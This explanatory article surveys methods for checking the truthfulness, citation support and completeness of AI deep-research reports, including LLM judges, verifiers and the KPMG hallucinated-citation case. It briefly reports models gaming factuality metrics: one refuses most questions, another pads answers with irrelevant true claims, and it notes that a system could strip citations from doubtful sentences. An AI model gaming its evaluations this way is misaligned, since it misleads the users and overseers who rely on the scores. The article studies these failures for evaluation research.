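# Measuring the truthfulness and completeness of AI research reports without human labels

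## What are truthfulness and completeness, and who decides them?

An AI research report is a long answer, with citations, to an open question. The system searches the web, reads what it finds and decides what to look for next, often over many rounds, before writing the report. Most large AI companies offer such a system, usually called "deep research". *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected reports from nine of these systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Meituan. Anthropic's system runs several research agents side by side, while Meituan's makes a plan, researches each section separately and then edits the sections together. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial systems from 2025 and counted between 25 and 87 checkable statements in the average report, depending on the system.

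Mayfield, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* that such reports should be complete, accurate and verifiable. Readers can't judge any of these qualities by a report's appearance. For example, a fluent report with 45 endnotes looks verifiable even if nobody has opened the sources.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025 KPMG International, which coordinates one of the four largest accounting and consulting networks, published a study of customer experience in the age of "agentic AI" (AI that carries out tasks on its own). Its country sections described companies that were supposedly already using such agents, and cited sources in 45 endnotes. In June 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero tried to trace those sources. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five endnotes cited a real source accurately, 28 cited a real source but paraphrased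 its title or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. About half of the claims the endnotes were meant to support appeared to be fake or misattributed.

GPTZero has an interest in finding false citations because it sells a tool that detects them, but several organizations in the case studies, which have no such interest, also disowned the claims. In Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a republished Financial Times article, the bank UBS called the passage about itself "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called theirs "not accurate", and Transport for London called theirs "misleading". KPMG took the study off its websites while it investigated. Nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG's staff used or how much of the text it wrote, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) also records. GPTZero infers from the pattern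 of errors that a language model was used, since a person would be unlikely to paraphrase title after title. By the time KPMG withdrew the study, trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had repeated its findings, and chatbots were citing it. A later research report could therefore have cited KPMG accurately and still repeated a false claim.

### Claims, truthfulness and completeness

A claim is one statement that a checker can find true or false. KPMG wrote that UBS used AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring. This sentence contains three claims, because the bank could have used agents in one area but not the others. The statement that agents are transforming banking is too vague to count as a claim.

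Truthfulness is the share of a report's checkable claims that are true as of a stated date. Completeness is the share of the content a good answer should have that the report includes. A fact the report gets wrong does not count as included.

Truthfulness and completeness can each rise at the other's expense. Suppose a good answer to a question contains 50 pieces of information. One system makes three safe claims, all true, so its truthfulness is 100% and its completeness is 3/50, or 6%. Another system makes 40 claims, 30 of them true, each supplying a different piece. Its truthfulness is 75% and its completeness is 60%. If the second system deleted every claim it was unsure of, its truthfulness would probably rise, but its completeness would fall with each true claim it deleted. Padding can also raise truthfulness. Adding 60 true but irrelevant claims to the second system's report would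 make 90 of its 100 claims true, while its completeness stayed at 60%.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports both maneuvers in smaller language models trained for factual accuracy. One model declined to answer most questions in a short-answer test, which raised its score because the metric excluded refusals. Another included supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies it wrote. When the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, the measured share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

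One common response is to include the number of true claims in the score. Amatya and colleagues use a fixed number, *K*, of claims that a full answer should reach, and define recall as the smaller of 1 and *S*/*K*. The final score is the harmonic mean of recall and *S*/*T*. With *K* = 50, the three-claim report gets 0.11 and the forty-claim report gets 0.67, which seems about right, but the padded report gets 0.95. The formula counts true claims whether or not anyone wanted them, so it measures volume. Measuring completeness requires some list of what belongs in the answer.

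Truthfulness and completeness need not conflict in practice. Among the systems that Wang and colleagues tested, DeepSeek's averaged 25 checkable statements per report and Gemini's averaged 87, and an automatic fact-checker judged 76.4% and 76.6% of them right. An AI grader gave the two systems 5.9 and 9.2 out of ten for coverage, a difference that a truthfulness score alone would miss. The figures only weakly support the trade-off that Wang and colleagues suspect between accuracy and volume, since the system with the most statements also had the second-highest share right.

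To measure completeness, someone must first list what a report should contain. Mayfield and colleagues build their list from nuggets, which are pieces of information that any good report should contain, each written as a question with its answer. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a report item by item, from the links between Wikipedia articles. It has 44,102 criteria for 144 research tasks. The best of 16 systems, Claude Opus 5, scored 57% on a measure that combines breadth and depth of coverage. Checking the facts in a report would not reveal what it left out. But the score depends on a list that a model drew from Wikipedia, and a reader with a narrower purpose might not need much of the other 43%. Completeness always depends on someone's judgment of what the question calls for, whereas the truth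 of a single claim mostly does not.

### Three standards for a claim

People who call a report accurate may mean that it matches the cited source, the best available evidence, or the opinion of human graders. The KPMG study shows how much a report's accuracy can depend on which of these standards is used.

Citation support is the narrowest of these. A claim has it if the cited source backs the claim. GPTZero judged this for the 33 endnotes it could trace and found that 12 sources supported their claims, 7 did so in part and 14 did not. The accuracy of an endnote was a poor guide to whether its source supported the claim. Only one of the five accurate endnotes led to a source that fully supported the text, while six of the 16 that GPTZero classed as hallucinations, because of wrong titles, authors or dates, did so. Citation support also cannot be judged for a claim without a citation. For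 example, a passage with no endnote in the KPMG study describes Sara, from the airline Emirates, as a chatbot that could change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot that cannot change flights.

A supported claim can still be false. If a report takes a user count from a company's 2022 press release and presents it as current, the source supports the number, but the number is wrong. A true claim can also cite a page that never mentions it. Truthfulness therefore has to be judged against the best evidence available on the stated date, whether or not the report cites it. For the UBS claims, the decisive evidence was a statement from the bank, which no endnote contained. For claims that could affect its judgment, the fact-checking step in Wu and colleagues' evaluator opens the cited pages first, then runs a limited search if they do not settle the matter. When the evidence is insufficient,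 Wang and colleagues' fact-checker can return "unknown" instead of "right" or "wrong", which does not mean the claim is false.

The third standard is agreement with people. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes it as standard practice to validate automatic graders of research reports by asking people which of two reports they prefer and counting how often the grader agrees. Wu and colleagues report that their evaluator matched the human choice, including ties, in 69 of 80 pairs. Such agreement is useful for predicting what readers will like, but it is weak evidence about truth, because a person can prefer the better-organized report without noticing that it contains more errors. Even an expert's careful verdict on a single claim is a measurement that can be wrong, and experts are expensive. Human verdicts usually serve as the reference because nothing better is available, and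 it is easy to forget that they are only a substitute for the truth.

### Judges, verifiers and the phrase "without human labels"

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of a language model. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic version as a function, *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where the judge receives the text *x* and some supporting material *C*, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and returns a verdict *ŷ*. Beyond these inputs, the judge has only what it learned in training. That may be enough to assess style, but it often isn't enough to check a claim that a railway introduced AI agents last spring, because the event may be more recent than the judge's training and absent from *C*.

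A verifier is an LLM judge that searches for evidence before it gives a verdict on a claim. After each action, such as a web search, it adds the result to what it has gathered and uses the full record to choose the next action or to stop and decide. You et al. call the broader class of judges that carry out their own checks "agentic". A verifier can still be wrong if it searches badly or misreads a good source, but it at least has access to the evidence on which truthfulness depends.

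A human label is a person's verdict on a claim or a report, used as the standard for comparison. Evaluation "without human labels" can mean quite different things across papers and products.

In the strict sense of "without human labels", no person checks anything. The developers either accept the judge model's verdicts or rely on agreement among several models. Neither method lets them tell how often the judge is wrong.

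More often, people grade only a calibration set, a sample of items that the judge also grades. Comparing the two sets of grades gives the judge's error rates, and the judge then grades new reports without human labels. Huang and colleagues checked their judge against human labels in this way, then used it to grade 16 systems on 144 tasks each. This method assumes that the judge errs on new reports about as often as it did on the calibration set.

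Labels can also be created by changing a date or reversing a finding in a correct passage, so that the right verdict is known in advance. Wu and colleagues made 119 controlled revisions to test whether evaluators recognize a change in quality. They still had people confirm the revisions, which is prudent because an edit meant to introduce an error may leave the sentence true. High scores on planted errors carry over to real errors only if the two are similar.

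### Measuring a judge: 1,000 claims from ten reports

Suppose ten research reports contain a total of 1,000 checkable claims, 900 true and 100 false, and a judge accepts or rejects each one. Two numbers describe the judge's reliability. Its sensitivity, the share of true claims it accepts, is 0.95, and its specificity, the share of false claims it rejects, is 0.70. The judge would then give the following verdicts.

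| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| False claims | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 885 claims and so reports a truthfulness of 88.5%, where the real figure is 90%. In general, if the true share is *p*, the judge reports

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity),

which here is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. An error of a point and a half looks harmless, and anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct for it. But the total is close only because two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. The judge got 75 verdicts wrong: it rejected 45 true claims and accepted 30 false ones. Those 30 are three per report on average, and they now carry a machine's approval.

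A worse judge can even produce a more accurate total. If the sensitivity stays at 0.95 but the specificity falls to 0.55, the judge accepts 855 true and 45 false claims. The total is 900, or 90%, which is exactly the correct figure, even though the judge now accepts 50% more false claims than before.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading for a related reason. The original judge scores 92.5%, but a judge that accepts every claim without reading any would score 90%, because nine claims in ten are true. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, removes this advantage. The judge that accepts everything gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the same as guessing, and a perfect judge gets 1. The original judge gets 0.65.

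*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that J is also the factor by which a judge shrinks real differences between systems. If only 80% of the claims in a second set of reports are true, the formula gives a measured rate of 82% for the same judge. The real gap of 10 points between the two sets becomes a measured gap of 6.5 (10 × 0.65). In one of the paper's examples, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 answers, about 8% of which contained one. The first judge caught 57% of the violations and the second caught 76%. The first had higher accuracy because the second raised more false alarms among the many harmless answers, but the second had the higher J.

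J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which suits comparisons between systems better than it suits a reader about to act on a report. A false claim that the judge accepted may harm that reader much more than a true claim wrongly flagged, which takes only a few minutes to recheck. Specificity therefore matters more to them, because it measures the share of false claims that the judge rejects.

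## Do the report's own citations support its claims?

The cheapest automatic check compares a report with the pages it cites. It needs no answer key and no new searches, because the report supplies the list of pages to open. A program carries it out in four steps:

1. Pair each sentence with the link cited for it.
2. Fetch the text of the linked page.
3. Ask an LLM judge whether the page supports the sentence.
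4. Divide the number of supported pairs by the number of pairs checked.

These steps sound mechanical, but each involves choices that can move the score a long way.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a widely used citation check for its 100 research tasks in 22 fields. A language model first lists the statements in a report with their links, keeping only one when several take the same fact from the same page. The model then reads each linked page and labels the statement "support" or "not support".

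Du and colleagues compute two measures from these verdicts. A report's citation accuracy is the number of supported pairs divided by the number of pairs checked, or zero if the report has no pairs. A system's citation accuracy is the average of this figure over all tasks. Its "effective citations" are the average number of supported pairs per task.

Averaging by task gives a report with few citations as much weight as one with many. Suppose a system writes one report with 2 citations, both supported, and another with 100 citations, 50 of them supported. Its citation accuracy is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%, although only 52 of its 102 citations (51%) are supported. Those 52 supported citations over two tasks give it 26 effective citations per task.

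In spring 2025 the four deep research systems in the benchmark scored as follows.

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Dividing effective citations by citation accuracy gives roughly 137 citations per Gemini report and 35 per Perplexity report. Around 25 citations in a typical Gemini report therefore did not support their claims, compared with three or four in a Perplexity report. Gemini's reports also had more than three times as many supporting citations, so which report is better depends on whether the reader plans to check the citations.

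### Working links, relevant pages, unsupported claims

A citation can fail because the link is dead, the page is about something else, or the page is on the right topic but doesn't support the sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested for these failures separately. The researchers, at the consulting firm PwC, gave 14 language models a web search tool and 130 queries from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online.

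A program that used no language model split each report into sentences and matched them to links. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. The link test checked whether the page opened. For the relevance test, an LLM judge received up to 5,000 characters of the page and assessed whether it covered the same topic as the sentence. For the support test ("Fact Check"), a judge compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, omitted the information or left the matter uncertain.

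The first column of results below gives the share of queries for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited report produced | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
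| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
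| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) mostly failed to produce a report with citations. For the other 11, links nearly always opened and usually led to a relevant page, but the page supported the sentence citing it only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links was dead, yet its cited pages failed to support the sentence more often than they supported it. Checking that a few links open and lead to relevant pages therefore tells a reader little about whether the citations support the claims.

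In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to models mixing up facts when they have to combine many pages. That seems plausible, but a model limited to two calls also writes a much less ambitious report, and its score may rest on very few citations (11 out of 14 would give 78.6%).

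The absolute scores are more doubtful than the gap between relevance and support. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it, so its sensitivity and specificity are unknown. If the judge accepted 75% of supported sentences and rejected 95% of unsupported ones, a true support rate of 60% would be measured as 47%. The rule for matching citations to sentences may also lower the scores, because it can assign a link to sentences it wasn't intended to support. Success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% can't be shares of 130 queries but would fit 30, 60 or 120, so some scores may be based on fewer than 130 reports.

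Studies that use other methods report different levels of citation accuracy. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2026) found between 40% and 80% across systems. *ReportBench* (2025), which used academic survey tasks, measured 78.9% for OpenAI's deep research system and 72.9% for Gemini's, the reverse of their order in DeepResearch Bench. Citation scores are comparable only when the same program and the same judge produced them, preferably on the same tasks, so the lower scores in *Cited but Not Verified* don't show that newer models cite worse than those of 2025.

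### How reliable is the judge, and what do failures mean?

Automated judges of citation support agree fairly well with people where researchers have published a comparison. Du and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against human verdicts on 100 statement–link pairs. It agreed with 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. If the human verdicts are treated as correct, Youden's J is 0.88. The sample is small, though. If half the pairs lacked support, 92% would mean 46 out of 50, and the judge's true rate on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

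*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama judge with human assessors on 100 citations from reports by two small models. The judge agreed with the assessors nearly as well as they agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.71. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

A failed check doesn't mean that the system invented the claim. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in three open-source deep research systems. In such a system, one agent searches and summarizes pages, another writes notes, and an orchestrating agent assembles the report, so a fact can pass through several rewrites before it reaches the reader. The researchers compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received. They sorted the errors into four types:

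- **Hallucination:** the agent's material does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the material supports the sentence, but that material had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has a citation, but not all the ones it needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrating agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes. A low support score can therefore reflect citation mistakes as well as hallucinations, and the two need different fixes. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrating agent to avoid uncited information and gave it raw excerpts instead of rewritten notes, the share of supported claims rose by five percentage points.

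Their error labels are uncertain. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the automatic method and the human annotators agreed on which of six labels to apply 76% of the time (kappa 0.62). Choosing among six labels is harder than deciding whether a source supports a claim, so this figure doesn't show that their judge was worse than the one Du and colleagues used.

### What the check misses

Citation accuracy covers only claims that have citations. In *ReportBench*, OpenAI's reports averaged 88 cited and 39 uncited statements, and Gemini's averaged 96 and 50, so roughly a third of the statements had no source to check. A system could raise its citation accuracy by deleting the link from every low-confidence sentence.

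Hirsch and colleagues close this loophole by using citation recall, which is the share of sentences needing a citation that have one that supports them. A sentence that needs a citation but has none counts as a failure. Suppose 100 sentences in a report need a source, 70 have one, and 56 of those sources support the text. Citation accuracy is 56 out of 70, or 80%, while citation recall is 56 out of 100, or 56%. Recall doesn't measure whether an uncited sentence is true, so checking that still takes a verifier.

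A program can't open some pages that a person could read. Onweller and colleagues ran into paywalls, blocks against automated visitors and timeouts, as well as deleted pages. Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 70 support their claims, 15 do not and 15 lead to pages that the program can't fetch. The report scores 70% if the program counts the unreadable pages as failures and 82% if it leaves them out. Counting them as failures penalizes a report for citing subscription journals, which may be its best sources, but leaving them out rewards a report for citing pages that nobody can open.

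Sentences that combine several sources cause a different problem. Suppose a report states that one country's exports grew twice as fast as another's and cites the two national statistics offices. Each page gives only one growth rate, so neither supports the comparison by itself. A program that judges each sentence–link pair separately, as Onweller and colleagues' does, could mark both citations as failures even though the sentence is correct. Giving the program all the cited pages at once solves this, but it then has to do arithmetic or draw inferences instead of simply comparing the sentence with the text.

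The most serious gap is that checking a citation does not assess the quality of the source. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of the systems tested on DeepResearch Bench, notes that the benchmark's citation check does not by itself establish a source's authority or the truth of every claim. A judge that compares a sentence with the cited page can accept the sentence even if the page is a press release, ten years old, or wrong.

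A report can also mislead when every source is accurate, because the system chose which sources to read. If eight trials of a drug found no benefit and two found a benefit, a report that cites only those two can still have perfect citation support. Venkit found that deep research systems remained highly one-sided on debatable questions.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of bias. It predicts the direction of the evidence in each document in a pool of candidates, then uses the recorded probability that the system would select each document to estimate the direction of the evidence in the whole pool. On questions from medical systematic reviews, reversing the document ranking changed this estimate 39.4% less than it changed a plain average of the documents the system had read. But the method needs a search log, which a reader of the finished report won't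 have, and it can't account for evidence outside the pool.

Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a report should also be judged on how openly it shows conflicts in the evidence and how much effort an audit takes. Both additions are reasonable. In particular, a sentence-by-sentence check can't reward a report for disclosing conflicts, because a sentence the report left out has no link to open.

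### A false claim with full support

The KPMG study from the previous section shows how a false claim can pass. Suppose that, before KPMG withdrew the study, an AI system wrote a report stating that Emirates passengers could change their flights by chatting with Sara, the airline's chatbot. The report links to the study. The link works, the page is relevant, and the passage matches the claim. The judge correctly returns "support", and the claim scores one out of one, although Sara is really a robot that can't change flights.

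Extra citations make the score a less reliable measure of truth. If the report also links to two trade articles that copied the passage, the false claim counts as three effective citations, because Du and colleagues' method merges duplicates only when they share a link. Another report that describes Sara correctly but links to the airline's home page scores zero out of one.

After KPMG took the study down, the first link would stop working. The claim would fail a test it had passed before, even though it had been false all along.

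### Why check citations anyway?

Almost anyone can check whether a citation supports a claim. A person can find out whether KPMG wrote that Sara can change a flight by reading the cited page, but finding out whether she actually can requires knowing something about the airline or where to ask. The judge also has the relevant text in front of it, and anyone who doubts its verdict can read the page themselves.

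This makes it practical to check every citation. Du and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one report thoroughly. They also found that a small, inexpensive model checks citations almost as accurately as a larger one.

A citation that doesn't support its claim is a defect even when the claim is true. Dassen and colleagues give the example of a model that states a correct fact but attributes it to a document with conflicting information. A reader who follows the link will either reject a true statement or give up on verifying it. Most readers won't follow it, and research that Dassen and colleagues cite shows that people trust text more when it has citations, even when the cited pages don't support it. The look of citations can sway LLM judges too. Both readers and judges can guard against this by opening the cited pages.

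"Checkable by any reader" is still somewhat optimistic when sources are long. Rasheed and Banerjee point out that the main burden for a careful reader is tracing which passage supports which sentence. A reader could verify a claim from a link to a 200-page PDF, but few will try. If the report quotes the relevant sentence or gives the page number, a person or a program can check the claim in seconds.

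## Are the claims true according to the wider evidence?

Checking whether a claim is true takes more steps than checking its citation, because the evidence may lie beyond the cited page. The score depends on how the checker carries out each step.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a report on consulting firms contains this sentence: "In October 2025 the firm published an influential study with 45 endnotes, 28 of which accurately cited a real source, and the affair will damage trust in consultants for years." A typical checker works through it in six steps:

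1. Split the sentence into separate statements. There are five here: the firm published a study in October 2025, the study was influential, it had 45 endnotes, 28 of them accurately cited a real source, and the affair will damage trust for years.
2. Restore the missing context. "The firm" becomes KPMG International, and "the study" becomes its study of customer experience.
3. Drop whatever nobody can check. The forecast about trust goes, and so does "influential", which is an opinion.
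4. Search for evidence on each of the three remaining claims.
5. Give each claim a verdict. The date and the number of endnotes are right. The third claim is false, because GPTZero found only five accurate endnotes. Another 28 cited a real source but paraphrased its title or invented details.
6. Average the verdicts. Two of the three claims are true, so the sentence scores 67%.

The third step is harder than it looks because opinions and facts often share a clause. *TriQua* (2026), a method for checking facts in long texts, instructs its language model to keep only the factual core in such cases, so "The innovative Company X released Product Y" becomes "Company X released Product Y". If a text reports someone else's opinion, the model is instructed to check whether that person or group expressed it.

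Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the verdict. If the checker doesn't work out which firm the sentence refers to, it will easily find some firm that published a study in October 2025. If the search returns only the words "28 cited a real source", cut off before the part about invented details, the checker may accept the false claim.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Most of these steps come from three earlier methods. Min and colleagues published FActScore in 2023 to grade biographies written by language models. It splits a text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. The method assumes that every statement is a checkable fact and that an encyclopedia article is enough to determine whether it is true.

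The second assumption matters even for biographies. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. The ranking of the models changed too. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search results had supported.

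SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks claims against Google search results instead of an encyclopedia. It rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, removes claims irrelevant to the question, and then runs several searches per claim. It assumes that the short extracts on a results page (snippets) contain the evidence.

Song and colleagues argued that SAFE's relevance filter also threw out many claims worth checking. Their method, VeriScore (2024), extracts only verifiable claims, using the neighboring sentences as context, so it needs no separate rewriting step. It still relies on search results for evidence, which works well for facts that a single line can confirm, such as a birthplace or a release date, but many sentences in a research report summarize a whole paper or compare several.

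### Searching for every claim, or tracing its source

Wang and colleagues built the fact-checker in DeepResearchEval for long reports. It divides a report into segments and extracts statements about numbers, events, dates, places and people. For each statement, an agent running on GPT-5-mini searches the web for up to 30 turns. The agent also gets the surrounding segment and the original research task, so it can identify which firm or year a statement refers to. It labels the statement "Right" if the evidence supports it, "Wrong" if the evidence contradicts it, and "Unknown" if there isn't enough evidence. The score is the share of all statements labeled Right.

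The agent doesn't need a citation, so it can check the roughly one-third of statements that a citation check skips. In *DailyReport* (2026), a test of AI systems on everyday search tasks, the checker runs its own searches but also treats the report's cited pages as key evidence. This combination seems sensible because the cited page is often the quickest way to find the right document, and the other search results can reveal errors in that page.

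Four experts labeled 80 statements to test Wang and colleagues' checker. Its verdicts matched the experts' labels 73% of the time when Wrong and Unknown both counted as negative. An expert assisted by GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 70% of them. If that review was right, and the experts and the checker were also right wherever they had agreed, the checker was about 90% accurate. But GPT-5.2 and the checker's model come from the same company, so they might make some of the same mistakes.

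Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, take a different approach to uncited claims. Writers often cite a source once and then rely on it for several sentences, so the evidence for an uncited claim may already be in the report. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence with a citation states that a type of solar cell has reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. The next sentence attributes this to the layering of different semiconductor materials, without a citation. A language model identifies which earlier sentences the uncited one depends on, and the checker tests it against their citations:

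*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ *C*(*r*₁) ∪ *C*(*r*₂) ∪ …

Here *C*(*s*) is the set of citations attached to sentence *s*, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the earlier sentences it depends on, and *V*(*s*) is the full set of pages to check. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence had their own citation. Tracing citations back let the checker test about 91% of them. A wrong guess about which sentence a claim depends on does limited harm, because the checker still has to find support on the page.

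Han and colleagues call the resulting score "claim factuality", but it measures citation support, since the checker reads only pages that the report cites. The score also excludes claims with no traceable source. The same solar example ends with a statement that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, which nothing in the report supports. This lowers a separate score for evidence coverage but doesn't change claim factuality. A system could therefore invent unsourced facts and still get a perfect factuality score.

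Neither design covers everything a careful reader would want to know. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to its citation, the relevant passage and the reliability of the source.

### DeepFact-Eval reads whole documents

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, designed a verifier for claims that a snippet can't settle. Called DeepFact-Eval, it judges one sentence at a time:

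1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means.
2. It writes up to five varied search queries to cover the relevant literature.
3. It retrieves the documents, and a cheaper model summarizes each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It gives a verdict with reasons, or runs a second round of searches if the evidence is still too thin.

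The fourth step matters most for claims that are nearly right. A summary may say that a study linked persistence to better listening scores among language learners. If the report claims that persistence was the main cause, the verifier has to check whether the study found other factors, such as motivation and age.

Huang and colleagues compared this verifier with older methods on 621 sentences from 15 research reports in fields such as public health and control theory. A sentence counted as true only if the wider literature backed every part of it, so inconclusive sentences counted as false. All the checkers in the table below used GPT-4.1. Their accuracy, sensitivity and cost come from the paper, while specificity and Youden's J are calculated from those figures and the share of sentences that were true, about 61%.

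| Checker | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 77% | 0.14 | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 61% | 0.12 | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 80% | 0.21 | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 59% | 0.17 | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 22% | 0.21 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of five | 77.9% | 88.2% | 62% | 0.50 | $0.30 |
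| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 76% | 0.64 | $1.16 |

The first four checkers rely on snippets. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent repurposed as a verifier. Another general agent, SmolAgents, reached 68.8% at $0.62 a claim.

A checker that accepted every sentence would be about 61% accurate, which is higher than any of the snippet-based methods and only eight points below GPT-Researcher. GPT-Researcher's accuracy is 13 points higher than SAFE's, but the two have the same J, so GPT-Researcher is no better than SAFE at telling true sentences from false ones. It scores higher mainly because it accepts nearly everything and most of the sentences were true.

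### Opposite mistakes

Snippet-based checkers tend to label a claim "unsupported" when their snippets don't contain the evidence, so they reject some true claims. The evidence is often missing because a sentence in a research report rarely repeats a line from its source, and its support may be spread over a paper's methods, results and appendix. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore and also found its rejections much less reliable than its acceptances.

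The way Huang and colleagues combined the verdicts made this worse. The snippet-based methods judge small claims, so the researchers marked a whole sentence false if any claim in it failed. If a checker accepts 80% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true sentence containing four claims only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Mistakes within a sentence probably aren't independent, so the real effect should be smaller, but some of the low sensitivity in the table must come from this rule.

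Reading too little of a page can cause the same problem in a citation check. The low-cost version of Han and colleagues' checker reads only the two most relevant excerpts from each source, about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. They tested it on 87 human-labeled claims, 82 supported and 5 unsupported. Its accuracy was 77.0%, which matches 67 correct verdicts and 20 mistakes. Since only five claims were unsupported, at least 15 of those mistakes must have been rejections of supported claims. Giving the checker four excerpts raised its accuracy to 79.3%.

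General research agents make the opposite mistake, treating the material they find on a claim's topic as confirmation of the claim. GPT-Researcher accepted about 78% of the false sentences. A larger search budget raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 a claim, while its accuracy fell to 68.3%. Finding more pages on the same topic won't expose an error in one detail unless the agent looks for that detail.

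DeepFact-Eval still misses some of these errors. One sentence described a research agent tested on "multi-hop" question sets, which require combining several facts, and listed Natural Questions among them. The verifier confirmed that the agent's developers had used the set and accepted the sentence, but Natural Questions is generally single-hop. In another case, a report stated that some researchers had trained a special model to grade long texts. The verifier found the same claim in a paper and accepted it. The human expert checked the original work and found that the researchers had used existing models instead.

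### How far to trust the comparison

The test may favor DeepFact-Eval. Experts revised the labels over several rounds, and in the last two they first read DeepFact-Eval's verdicts and reasons. They could reject its arguments, but they never saw equally detailed ones from SAFE or VeriScore.

Results on older datasets, whose labels DeepFact-Eval couldn't have influenced, are somewhat reassuring. It matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, which covers general questions, but only 55% in ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. Huang and colleagues had people review disagreements from all three datasets, and the reviewers often sided with DeepFact-Eval, which raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% on SciFact and 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. But reviewing only disagreements can only raise the score, because reviewers never see the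 cases where DeepFact-Eval and the original label were both wrong.

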